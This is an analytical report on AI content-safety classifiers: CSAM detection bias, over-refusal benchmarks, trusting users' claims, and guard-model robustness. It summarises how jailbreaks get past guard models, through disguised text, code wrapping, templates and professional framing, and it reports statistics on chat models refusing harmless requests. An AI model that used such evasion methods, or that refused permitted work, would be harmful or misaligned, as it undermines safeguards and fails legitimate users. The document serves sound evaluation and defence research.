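OpenAI evaluated the classifier on a fixed test set and on images that users had uploaded. On the uploads, it estimated that the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the older tool while finding about as many abusive ones. This estimate also limits how precise the older tool could have been. If the older tool flagged 100 images and the new one flagged 52, with the same number of abusive images in each set, that number could be at most 52, so at least 48 of the older tool's flags were wrong.

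A better classifier could therefore have avoided much of that waste. But the comparison doesn't show that both tools found the same children. The new one could have missed some abusive images that the older one caught, while finding an equal number that the older one missed.

Another company also can't use the estimate to predict what share of its own flags will be right. ROOST notes that precision on a fixed test set can be very different from precision on real traffic, where abusive images are usually much rarer. One early user, invideo AI, said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That rate doesn't measure precision, because a company may confirm a flag without banning anyone, or ban a user for another reason.

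The results by race are the most worrying. The classifier's recall was about 61.3% for abusive images tagged as showing Black people, so it would miss about 387 in every 1,000. That is 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other racial groups reported, where recall was between 84.5% and 90.3% and the classifier would miss 97 to 155 in every 1,000.

This gap could easily be missed in an overall figure. If 10% of the test images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its overall recall would be about 85%.

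Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test set reflects real cases, images of abuse involving Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They point out that American racial categories don't measure physical features, so the tags are a rough guide to what differs between the pictures. They expect other classifiers to have similar biases, but no other developer has published the figures needed to check. Tools trained on different material, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, probably perform differently.

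OpenAI also reported results by estimated age and sex, and separately for photographs and AI-generated images. The classifier was weaker on images of the youngest children, according to ROOST, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. The model card also lists as limitations the lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM classifiers, and ROOST has started a research project on the accuracy of existing tools.

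### Which errors better training could remove

The gap between racial groups looks mostly like a training problem, since a Black child's age is not inherently harder to establish than another child's. The classifier may have had too few examples of Black children, or poorer ones, and it may have learned signs of youth that work less well for some groups. If the people who labelled the training images tended to overestimate Black children's ages, the classifier would have learned that mistake too. OpenAI has not established the cause, but errors for East African faces have fallen in the NIST tests, which suggests that developers can narrow such gaps.

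A company could also catch more of these images by lowering the threshold for everyone, but this would wrongly flag more pictures. Lowering it only for images of Black people would require software to guess the race of everyone in every picture, and innocent pictures of Black adults would be more likely to be flagged. More representative training data would avoid that trade-off.

Confusion about the age of 18 can't explain the weakness on the youngest children, because nobody mistakes a toddler for an adult. The classifier may have seen too few images of them. It may also have trouble deciding whether a picture of a small child is sexual or an ordinary family photograph. Better training could help with both problems, but that decision might also depend on who took the picture and why, which the picture may not show.

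Training can't remove all errors in judging whether a real person near 18 is an adult, because an image doesn't show a date of birth and a 17-year-old can look as old as an 18-year-old. Age estimators' errors have fallen since 2014 and may fall further, so the best systems probably haven't reached the limit of accuracy yet. A verified date of birth would settle the close cases if the company could also confirm that it belonged to the person in the picture.

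How much this limit matters depends on what else the company allows. If a generator refuses all sexual images, it seldom matters whether the person shown is 17 or 19. A product that allows sexualised pictures of adults, as Grok did in January 2026, has to judge age correctly every time. In September 2026, OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts meant to produce forbidden sexual images. The more capable of its two models let 0.52% through undetected and the other 1.04%, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. The percentages fit 1, 2 and 4 images out of 193, so the differences could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't break the results down by the age of the people shown.

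Generated people have no real age, a problem that neither more training nor a date of birth can solve. Suppose viewers guess the age of a generated woman, and their guesses average 20 with a standard deviation of 3 years. About 25% of them will think she is under 18. The arithmetic is the same as for the age estimator, but these viewers haven't made a mistake about her real age.

Even if a classifier learned to predict that 25% accurately, the company would still have to decide whether it was enough to block the picture. To block every sexual picture in which at least one viewer in ten would see a child, the company would have to block those with an average guessed age below about 21.8. If it required half the viewers to see a child, the cutoff would be 18. American law refers to an ordinary person and English law to the predominant impression, but neither gives a percentage.

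## Whether the framing of a prompt informs a filter or misleads it

Besides their age, users may state a profession, purpose or genre in a request, for example that they work in a hospital or are writing a novel. This framing is often true and can change which answer is acceptable, but anyone can type it, and a filter usually can't check it.

### A nurse and an anonymous user

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous for an adult. One says she is a ward nurse, and the other gives no reason. A filter that accepts the nurse's claim will also answer anyone who pretends to be a nurse, while one that ignores it has to treat both messages alike and either block the nurse or answer everybody. The person who gives no reason may also have a good one, such as an elderly father who can't remember how many tablets he took.

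How much the claim is worth depends on who makes it. It changes the odds that a user means harm as follows:

odds after the claim = odds before × (share of harmful users who make the claim / share of other users who make it)

Suppose 1,000 users ask about the painkiller. Ten mean harm, and 300 of the other 990 truthfully say they are nurses. If only one of the ten harmful users pretends to be a nurse, the odds that someone who makes the claim means harm are 1:300, compared with 1:99 for all users. But if the filter allows answers only for people who say they are nurses, the other nine have a reason to say so too. Once they do, the odds rise to 1:30, and the claim indicates a higher risk of harm than average.

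| Rule | Harmful users answered | Other users blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everybody | 10 | 0 |
| Block everybody | 0 | 990 |
| Answer only self-described nurses, one harmful user lies | 1 | 690 |
| Answer only self-described nurses, all ten lie | 10 | 690 |

In the last row, the filter stops nobody who means harm and still blocks 690 people who don't, so the company would do better to answer everybody. A filter that relies on users' claims gives people a reason to lie, and attackers do phrase their requests in professional language.

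Some framing changes the task itself, so a filter doesn't have to trust the user. A question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft has a harmless answer whoever asks it. Fiction also changes the task, though only partly. A novel may need a character who poisons somebody, but the scene doesn't need a method that works, and an output filter can check whether the text contains one. When a user claims to have a particular job, the answer contains nothing similar to check.

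How far a filter should trust a claim also depends on whether the claim would make it stricter or more lenient. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026), evaluators rated the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, the same advice scored 5 out of 7 from evaluators who knew nothing about the user's circumstances and 3 from evaluators who knew those circumstances. A filter can usually take a user's word about a vulnerability, because someone who lies about it only gets a more cautious answer. The same reasoning supports using the lower of a person's stated and apparent ages.

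### CASE-Bench

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that people think context should count. It pairs each of 450 requests that look harmful with two contexts, one that would make answering safe and one that would make it unsafe. The contexts follow contextual integrity, a theory from privacy research that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it and which norms apply between them. Each context therefore uses a fixed form to describe details such as who is asking and why.

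According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, for a total of roughly 19,000 judgements. Sun and colleagues had calculated in advance how many they would need to detect a real difference between the conditions.

Sun and colleagues found that context changed people's verdicts, with a p-value below 0.0001. If context made no difference, a gap at least as large as theirs would turn up by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. This is strong evidence of an effect, but not of a large one, since even a small effect produces a tiny p-value when there are enough judgements. In a summary for general readers, the researchers write that people judge the same response "very differently" depending on the situation.

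Seven language models, most of them from 2024, then judged the same items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human majority most often, at 89.5%, followed by the open models Llama 3 70B at 86.1% and Qwen2 72B at 83.6%. GPT-4o came last at 77.8%, behind the smaller GPT-4o mini at 81.0%, so the more capable model wasn't always the better judge of context. The mismatches were especially noticeable when commercial models judged requests in safe contexts. Some mismatches may have been on items where the human vote was close, which the majority label hides.

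CASE-Bench presents each context as a fact, so neither the human judges nor the models had to consider whether the user had made it up. The results measure how well the models weigh true context. In a product, much of this information would come from the user, and a model that always agreed with the human majority could still answer anyone who convincingly invented a safe context.

### Words that sound dangerous

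Filters can also misjudge honest prompts, because certain words raise the score whatever they mean in the sentence. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill time at an airport, and 200 unsafe questions for comparison. They tested chat models rather than separate classifiers. Llama 2, Meta's chat model at the time, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%.

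Llama 2 did worst on questions that named a harmless setting, such as a game or a film. It fully refused 24 of those 25 questions, usually after recognising the setting. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that training had made the model too sensitive to particular words.

XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of it properly. They built a much larger test of 80,000 prompts by having a language model rewrite toxic requests as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious. Claude 2.1 rejected 73% of these and an early version of GPT-3.5 rejected 49%, while newer models generally rejected fewer. Both sets of figures are now out of date and are weak evidence of how often today's models refuse harmless questions.

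Quotation causes a similar mistake. Someone who writes that a slander against Jews comes from medieval stereotypes has to repeat it to rebut it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether classifiers could make that distinction. The toxicity classifier Perspective flagged 20% of replies opposing hate speech. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of them hateful, and it mistook 10.2% of replies correcting misinformation for misinformation.

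GPT-4 misclassified 4.5% of replies that only mentioned the harmful words when it had correctly recognised them as mentions, compared with 15.8% when it had not. Prompts that explained the difference between using and mentioning such words significantly reduced the errors. The quoted words and the rebuttal were both in the text, so GPT-4 had misread its input, a problem that better classifiers can fix.

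Dialect is harder because the people who label the training data can misjudge it before the classifier does. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. Models trained on such labels reproduced the bias. When Sap's team told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. This context made the labels fairer without relying on the writer's own claims.

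Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, retested several scoring tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcribed interviews, and found that most still had this bias.

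Sabadin and colleagues tested more recent classifiers, including three guard models released in 2025. The harmless examples included rebuttals of hate speech, friendly uses of reclaimed slurs and ordinary swearing. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or open insults, so a classifier couldn't find them by vocabulary alone. The table gives the English results. The ranking score is the chance that a classifier scores a random hateful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

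| Classifier | Harmless examples flagged | Hateful examples missed | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The guard models were clearly better than the older type of classifier, but even the best of them flagged a quarter of the harmless examples. Native speakers who labelled the same English examples scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. The examples were deliberately difficult, and developers had built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since all three are connected with a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour.

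Sometimes a filter can't tell from the words alone whether a message is harmful. A message asking a 13-year-old not to tell her mother about a chat could come from an older brother planning a surprise present or from an adult stranger. The filter would need to know who sent it.

### Prompts and pictures that are harmful only together

When a request combines an image and text, the context needed to judge one may be in the other. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a mushroom and ask for an identification card with a caption, under a policy that forbids captions that are wrong about whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

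| | Caption: "safe to eat" | Caption: "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a death cap, a deadly species | Violates | Acceptable |
| Photo of an ordinary button mushroom | Acceptable | Violates |

If all four requests are equally common, each photo and each caption violates the policy half the time. A filter that checks only the photo has nothing to go on, and neither has one that checks only the caption. Adding their scores together doesn't help either. Let *s* be the score for the photo, *t* the score for the caption and *θ* the threshold. To catch both violations, the system needs:

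s(death cap) + t(safe) > θ and s(button) + t(poisonous) > θ

To let both acceptable cards through, it needs:

s(death cap) + t(poisonous) ≤ θ and s(button) + t(safe) ≤ θ

Adding the first two inequalities puts the sum of all four scores above 2θ, while adding the other two puts the same sum at 2θ or below, so no set of scores can satisfy all four inequalities. The classifier therefore has to examine the photo and the caption together, so that the effect of one can depend on the other.

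The request for a picture of a friend in a hospital bed is easier in one respect, because a real person and a hospital scene are a problem only in combination. A filter could catch the combination by adding a score for each. Two filters that decide separately would have to block every photo of a real person or every hospital scene to stop the fabricated picture.

An output filter can catch the false mushroom card because the finished image contains both the mushroom and the caption. A text reply gives the filter less information. If someone uploads a picture of the death cap and asks how to cook it, the reply could be an ordinary recipe for mushrooms on toast, and a filter that read only the recipe would not flag it.

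The rest of a conversation can also change the meaning of a picture. *MTMCS-Bench*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues, pairs safe and unsafe dialogues about realistic images. In some, a harmful purpose emerges gradually over several messages. In others, the same scene serves an innocent goal in one dialogue and an exploitative one in the other, so a filter that checked only the picture would give it the same score both times.

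Training on such cases seems to help a lot. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tests a model called JudiAct on variants of the same situation that call for different actions. The score combined how well a model diagnosed the situation with whether it chose the right action for both variants. When the rules changed, JudiAct scored 70.2%, compared with 17.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that handles text and images. On another part of the test, JudiAct scored only 42.0%, but the two general models tested scored 5.1% and 10.0%.

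### Whether better models reduce both kinds of error

The engineering view would be wrong about framing if better models only traded one kind of error for the other, as changing a threshold does. Much of the difference among older models looked like a shift in strictness. Cui and colleagues ranked 32 chat models by how many toxic prompts they rejected, and again by how many harmless prompts they rejected. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Later versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer harmless prompts but also accepted more toxic ones.

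Some models, however, were better at both allowing harmless text and catching harmful text. On XSTest, GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the harmless questions, mostly ones about private details of fictional characters, and refused all but one of the unsafe questions. In the misinformation test by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of corrections, compared with 22.1% for GPT-3.5, and missed 8.0% of the misinformation, compared with 13.9%.

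In English, the larger version of Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless examples and missed fewer hateful ones than the smaller version. In Arabic, it also flagged fewer harmless examples (28.7% instead of 43.4%), but it missed more hateful ones (63.4% instead of 49.7%). The larger model was more lenient in Arabic but not much better at telling the two kinds of example apart, with a ranking score of 0.59 compared with 0.55.

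The models in these comparisons differ in many ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. To build OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had three language models explain each prompt before judging it, then took a majority vote. By majority, the models wrongly rejected 4.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 5.3% for human experts, but passed 16% of toxic ones, compared with 8% for the experts. With this reasoning step, the models' overall accuracy was 93%, one point below the experts'.

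More recent models can use an explanation of what something means. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, on prompts containing slang or events that were probably too recent for their training. Adding a short definition raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, and irrelevant definitions did little harm. But the models rarely changed their verdicts when given a policy that contradicted their training, such as one that classed neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe. They might also disregard a true but unusual reason for a request.

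Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested how chat models respond when a user gives a reason for a request that looks harmful. They gave 14 models 398 such requests, each with and without an innocent purpose adapted from CASE-Bench. For each request, a checklist of about 18 items set out what an honest user would need to know. Another model rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful.

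| Model | Checklist covered, request alone | Checklist covered, purpose stated | Harm score, request alone | Harm score, purpose stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Every model gave much more of the information when the prompt stated the purpose, so the models had been withholding information they could have given. All the simulated users were honest, but a liar who typed the same sentence would get the same reply, so the harm scores are also a rough guide to what a liar would gain. With GPT-5.4, honest users got twice as much help with a small rise in the harm score. DeepSeek's harm score rose more than three times as much, with only a slightly larger gain in help. The risk of accepting a stated purpose therefore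 depends heavily on how the model then answers. Some replies can still be harmful even when the average harm score is below 4.

When simulated users explained themselves over several messages, the models covered between 37.0% and 75.2% of the checklist, but the harm scores rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points from the first reply. Part of that rise comes from scoring each conversation by its worst reply, since more replies mean more chances of a bad one. Scores also rose when users only complained or rephrased the request, though usually by less. Complaining got users much less information than explaining did.

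A company can rely less on the user's word by judging the chatbot's answer instead. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes safety training that focuses on the reply's content. In the painkiller example, the chatbot could give the maximum dose printed on the packet, the warning signs of an overdose and advice on where to get urgent help. That would help both the nurse and the man worried about his father. The nurse would still have to persuade the system of her profession only if she needed more specialised detail.

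To evaluate this training, OpenAI still needed to sort prompts by intent, and it did so from the prompt alone. It acknowledges that intent can be subjective and that its classifier tends to be conservative, labelling as malicious some prompts that could have a legitimate use.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks. Replies that turned an ambiguous request into a safer task were substantially less likely to give dangerous help. But the models often failed to stay safe across all versions of a task, and rewording an ambiguous request could change how they handled it. Keeping an answer general didn't reliably make it safe either, so an output filter would still have to check it.

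## Whether classifiers hold against attacks they were not trained on

A classifier that does well on ordinary requests may do badly on attacks, also called jailbreaks, which are inputs built to get forbidden content past it. An honest user may reword a request once or twice, but someone who wants forbidden content can reword it hundreds of times until a version gets through.

Developers can only train a classifier on attacks that somebody has found or thought of. The classifier may learn to recognise a phrase or format that those attacks share instead of the request itself. An attacker who works out what triggers it can change that feature and keep the request. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against such attacks, describes early filters that measured how predictable a prompt's text was. These filters could detect attacks containing strings of gibberish, but not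 attacks in readable language.

Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a chance *q* of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If a classifier catches 99.9% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker's chances are higher if they learn from each refusal and lower if they keep repeating a failed idea. The company may also suspend the account before the attacker succeeds.

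### Fixed tests, new tests and attackers who adapt

The most common way to test a classifier is with a fixed set of prompts, often a published one, which makes results easy to compare. But developers may have trained the classifier on those prompts or very similar ones, and a high score may then mean only that it has learned those prompts.

Testing with new prompts that the developers could not have used avoids this problem. The generalisation gap is the drop in performance from familiar prompts to new ones. But people usually write the new prompts without seeing how the classifier responds, as they did in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0.

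In an adaptive test, people or programs attack a particular system, see what it blocks and change their approach. These tests come closest to what a determined attacker does, but their results are the hardest to interpret because they depend on the attackers' skill, time and motivation. If the attackers find few ways through, the classifier may be strong or the attackers may be weak.

Tests also differ in what they count as a success. Wang and colleagues separate the share of attacks that pass the classifier from the share that succeed. An attack succeeds only if the chat model then gives a harmful answer:

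share that succeed = share that pass the classifier × share of those that the model answers harmfully

Most of the figures below are for the classifier alone, so they overstate how often an attacker would get what they wanted from a well-trained chat model. For example, if 80% of attacks pass the classifier and the chat model refuses 90% of those, 8% of attacks succeed.

Wang and colleagues criticise existing defences for working only with certain chat models or against certain types of attack. They also write that most tests focus on how many attacks a defence stops, and often leave out the delay and memory use it adds and the share of harmless requests it blocks. They propose measuring these as well.

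### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and other developers on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, including both attacks that people had used in 2022 and 2023 and ordinary chatbot questions. The other 145 were new, and many of them presented a request as part of someone's work, such as academic research or testing a company's security.

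Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that a guard model's ability to generalise should matter more than its overall accuracy, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely.

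However, the two accuracy figures are not comparable, because accuracy counts correct verdicts on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets contain these in very different proportions. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that called every prompt safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. This drop of more than 30 points would look like a generalisation gap, although the model caught no attacks in either set.

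Recall on the harmful prompts alone is a fairer comparison. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but it is possible to estimate it from the published figures. Qwen3Guard judged 91.2% of all the harmless prompts correctly. If it did equally well on the harmless prompts in both sets, its recall was:

- public prompts: (0.910 × 1,300 − 0.912 × 500) / 800 = 727 / 800 = 91%
- new prompts: (0.338 × 145 − 0.912 × 10) / 135 = 40 / 135 = 30%

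LlamaGuard-3-8B, from Meta, judged 97.3% of the harmless prompts correctly, so the same calculation gives:

- public prompts: (0.511 × 1,300 − 0.973 × 500) / 800 = 178 / 800 = 22%
- new prompts: (0.248 × 145 − 0.973 × 10) / 135 = 26 / 135 = 19%

The assumption about harmless prompts makes little difference because the new set contains only ten of them. Qwen3Guard's recall on the new harmful prompts was between 29% and 36%, whether it judged all ten harmless prompts correctly or none.

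| Guard model | Reported fall in accuracy | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new | Harmless prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 91% | 30% | 9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 83% | 44% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 points | 49% | 23% | 6% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 22% | 19% | 3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 points | 59% | 50% | 36% |
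| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 50% | 49% | 34% |

Qwen3Guard's recall fell by about 61 percentage points, slightly more than the fall in accuracy that Young reported. LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall shrinks to 3 points when measured by recall. That could easily be chance, since the new set has only 135 harmful prompts and the margin of error is about 7 points either way. LlamaGuard-3-8B missed roughly four in five of both the old and the new attacks.

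A small gap is therefore a poor reason to choose a guard model. The two models with the smallest gaps in the table also had the highest recall on the new prompts, but they wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts. Some of their apparent success against new attacks probably came from flagging many prompts, whether harmful or not.

The same problem affects another of Young's findings, that smaller guard models did better than larger ones from the same family. LlamaGuard-3-1B had an overall accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for LlamaGuard-3-8B. But the smaller model was also far stricter, and nearly two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful, which favours a strict model. The difference in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which model is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

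### Why the best models fell so far

Young suspects some guard models had trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also differed in that many gave a plausible reason for asking, while most of the public ones made their purpose obvious. Young's team wrote the new prompts in styles it expected to work, so they don't represent the attacks a company would typically receive.

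Some of the new prompts may not be attacks. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, so the request is harmful only if the person asking is lying.

Ten more prompts were deliberately close to the boundary, such as a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. The guard models let 88% of these through, which Young counted as errors. In another, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. A shop might refuse, but the message contains nothing that a guard model for violence, hate or crime should obviously flag.

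The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. This shows they applied the same standard, but it doesn't provide the fact missing from the supplier's message.

Removing the most doubtful groups of prompts shows roughly how much the labels matter. These groups are 28 requests presented as company business, 10 boundary cases and 10 appeals to sympathy or urgency. Without those 48 prompts, the new set would have 87 harmful ones. Qwen3Guard flagged about 40 harmful prompts in total. Even if all 40 were among the remaining 87, its recall would be 46%, still only half its recall on the public prompts.

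That leaves 47 requests presented as research. Some of those are doubtful too, such as one about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. If most of the 47 were acceptable, Qwen3Guard might have caught nearly all the clearly harmful prompts, and Young's published totals don't rule this out. Recall did fall if one accepts the labels, but part of the fall probably reflects missing facts and disputed boundaries instead of a weakness in the classifiers.

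Nearly all the guard models failed on the requests presented as company business. LlamaGuard-3-1B caught 7 of 28, and the combined error rate of 96.8% implies that the other models caught only one or two between them. Running several of these models together would therefore have added almost no protection against these prompts.

Young also found a fault unrelated to judging context. Guard models are language models, and two of them sometimes answered the prompt instead of labelling it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%. Some answers contained the kind of material the model was supposed to block, which Young considers more dangerous than an ordinary missed attack.

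A user wouldn't normally see a guard model's output, because other software reads the verdict and acts on it. The danger depends on what that software does when the output contains no verdict. If it lets the prompt through, an attacker only has to prevent the guard model from giving a verdict. If it blocks the prompt, the attack fails, but harmless requests that don't get a verdict are blocked too.

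These missing verdicts may also explain why Young gives two miss rates for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, 12.5% in one place and 51% in another. The lower rate may count only prompts that the model labeled safe, while the higher one also counts those that got no readable verdict. A company that blocked every prompt the model didn't label safe would get a recall closer to 87% than to 50%, but also more false positives.

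### The same requests, rewritten

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of different mixtures by rewriting each of 100 unsafe plain-English prompts using three known types of attack. One disguises the text, another presents the request as part of a computer program, and the third wraps it in a set template. The underlying requests stayed the same, so any fall in recall came from the rewriting.

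| Version of the 100 prompts | Blocked by LlamaGuard-8B |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| Template | 50% |
| Program code | 20% |
| Disguised text | 12% |

Every prompt contained the information the classifier needed, but in an unfamiliar form. These are failures of the classifier, of the kind that better training should fix according to the engineering view. The test included no harmless code or harmless disguised text, so it doesn't show how often a stricter filter would wrongly block programmers. It also doesn't show how many of the rewritten prompts would have produced a useful answer from a chatbot.

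Later results suggest that developers can block a type of attack once they know about it. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama Guard 4, OpenAI's moderation tool and its own system, also called GuardrailAgent. The table shows how many attacks each detected by checking the prompt, the reply or both, when protecting an older open chat model. The paper tests harmless prompts separately.

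| | OpenAI's moderation tool | Llama Guard 4 | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Attacks from a public collection | 49% | 54% | 88% |
| Attacks revised by a program, method A | 39% | 51% | 78% |
| Attacks revised by a program, method B | 54% | 67% | 76% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 2.2% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Llama Guard 4 caught every disguised prompt but missed nearly half the attacks from the public collection. Its predecessor caught 12% of the disguised prompts in the test by Yang and colleagues, but that test used different prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

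All three systems had trouble with attacks that a program revised automatically. The program used feedback from the chat model, not from the classifier, so even these results don't show what would happen if an attacker targeted the classifier itself. The harmless prompts were also fairly easy to classify, because a chatbot wrote them as safe and legal instructions, with some role-play added. The false positive rates would probably be higher on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

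### Classifiers that keep learning

If new attacks keep appearing, a classifier could keep learning after its release. The system that Yang and colleagues built, AdaptiveGuard, tries to recognise when a prompt is unlike anything in its training. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers, *f(x)*, and measures how far that list is from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

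*μ_c* is the average for one class, safe or unsafe, and Σ measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. A difference counts for less if prompts often differ in that way. If a prompt is far from both averages, AdaptiveGuard treats it as a new kind of attack and adjusts a small part of the model to block others like it.

This worked well on the attacks Yang and colleagues chose. AdaptiveGuard recognised 95.5% of the unfamiliar attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it marked as unfamiliar were attacks. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance against each new type of attack. Training a model on new examples can make it worse at handling old ones, but after the final updates AdaptiveGuard still had an F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard-8B.

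But an unusual prompt isn't necessarily harmful. A message that includes an odd file or is written in a rare dialect might also look unfamiliar, and the system could learn to block similar messages. A harmful request that reads like an ordinary work email might not look unfamiliar. The method therefore seems better suited to strangely formatted attacks than to the business requests that defeated most of the guard models in Young's test.

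GuardrailAgent keeps a store of known attacks and summaries of published attack methods, which it updates from the internet. If its prompt check misses an attack but its output check catches the harmful reply, it adds the prompt to the store. Starting with an empty store and using only this feedback, it raised its detection rate on prompts from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

The feedback depends on the output check detecting the failure. In a separate test, Chang and colleagues used only attacks that had produced unsafe replies from the chat model. GuardrailAgent's prompt check missed 13.7% of these, and its output check caught just 15.9% of the ones that got past, so the system would have learned nothing from the rest. Full checking took about ten seconds and cost nearly a cent per request, with most of the time spent waiting for outside models to respond.

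Chang and colleagues also attacked their own system. They added text meant to confuse the model that checks prompts, but this didn't reliably work. When they reworded attacks to look less like the system's stored examples, more got past the comparison with those examples, but another check caught enough of them that overall detection rose slightly. This is encouraging, though a real attacker would try to get past all the checks at once.

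### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that classifiers can resist determined attackers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system to stop chatbots from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal attacks, in which a single method works for most questions on a subject. Such an attack would in effect give anyone who learned of it a chatbot with no safeguards on that subject.

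Anthropic generated most of the training data from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution:

1. The developers list what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests covering every item on the list, with both harmless and harmful replies.
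3. Other software translates and rephrases these examples, rewrites them in the style of known attacks and generates new attacks.
4. The developers train the classifiers on all of this material, along with a large number of ordinary harmless requests.

Because the rules are in plain language, the developers can revise the list when a new danger appears and generate new examples from it. The half of the list that covers harmless content helps the classifier learn what not to flag.

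One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply as the chatbot writes it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the reply stops.

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal attack and offered up to $15,000. The participants tried to get answers to ten weapons-related questions and could change their approach whenever the system refused. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with roughly as much detail as that model's.

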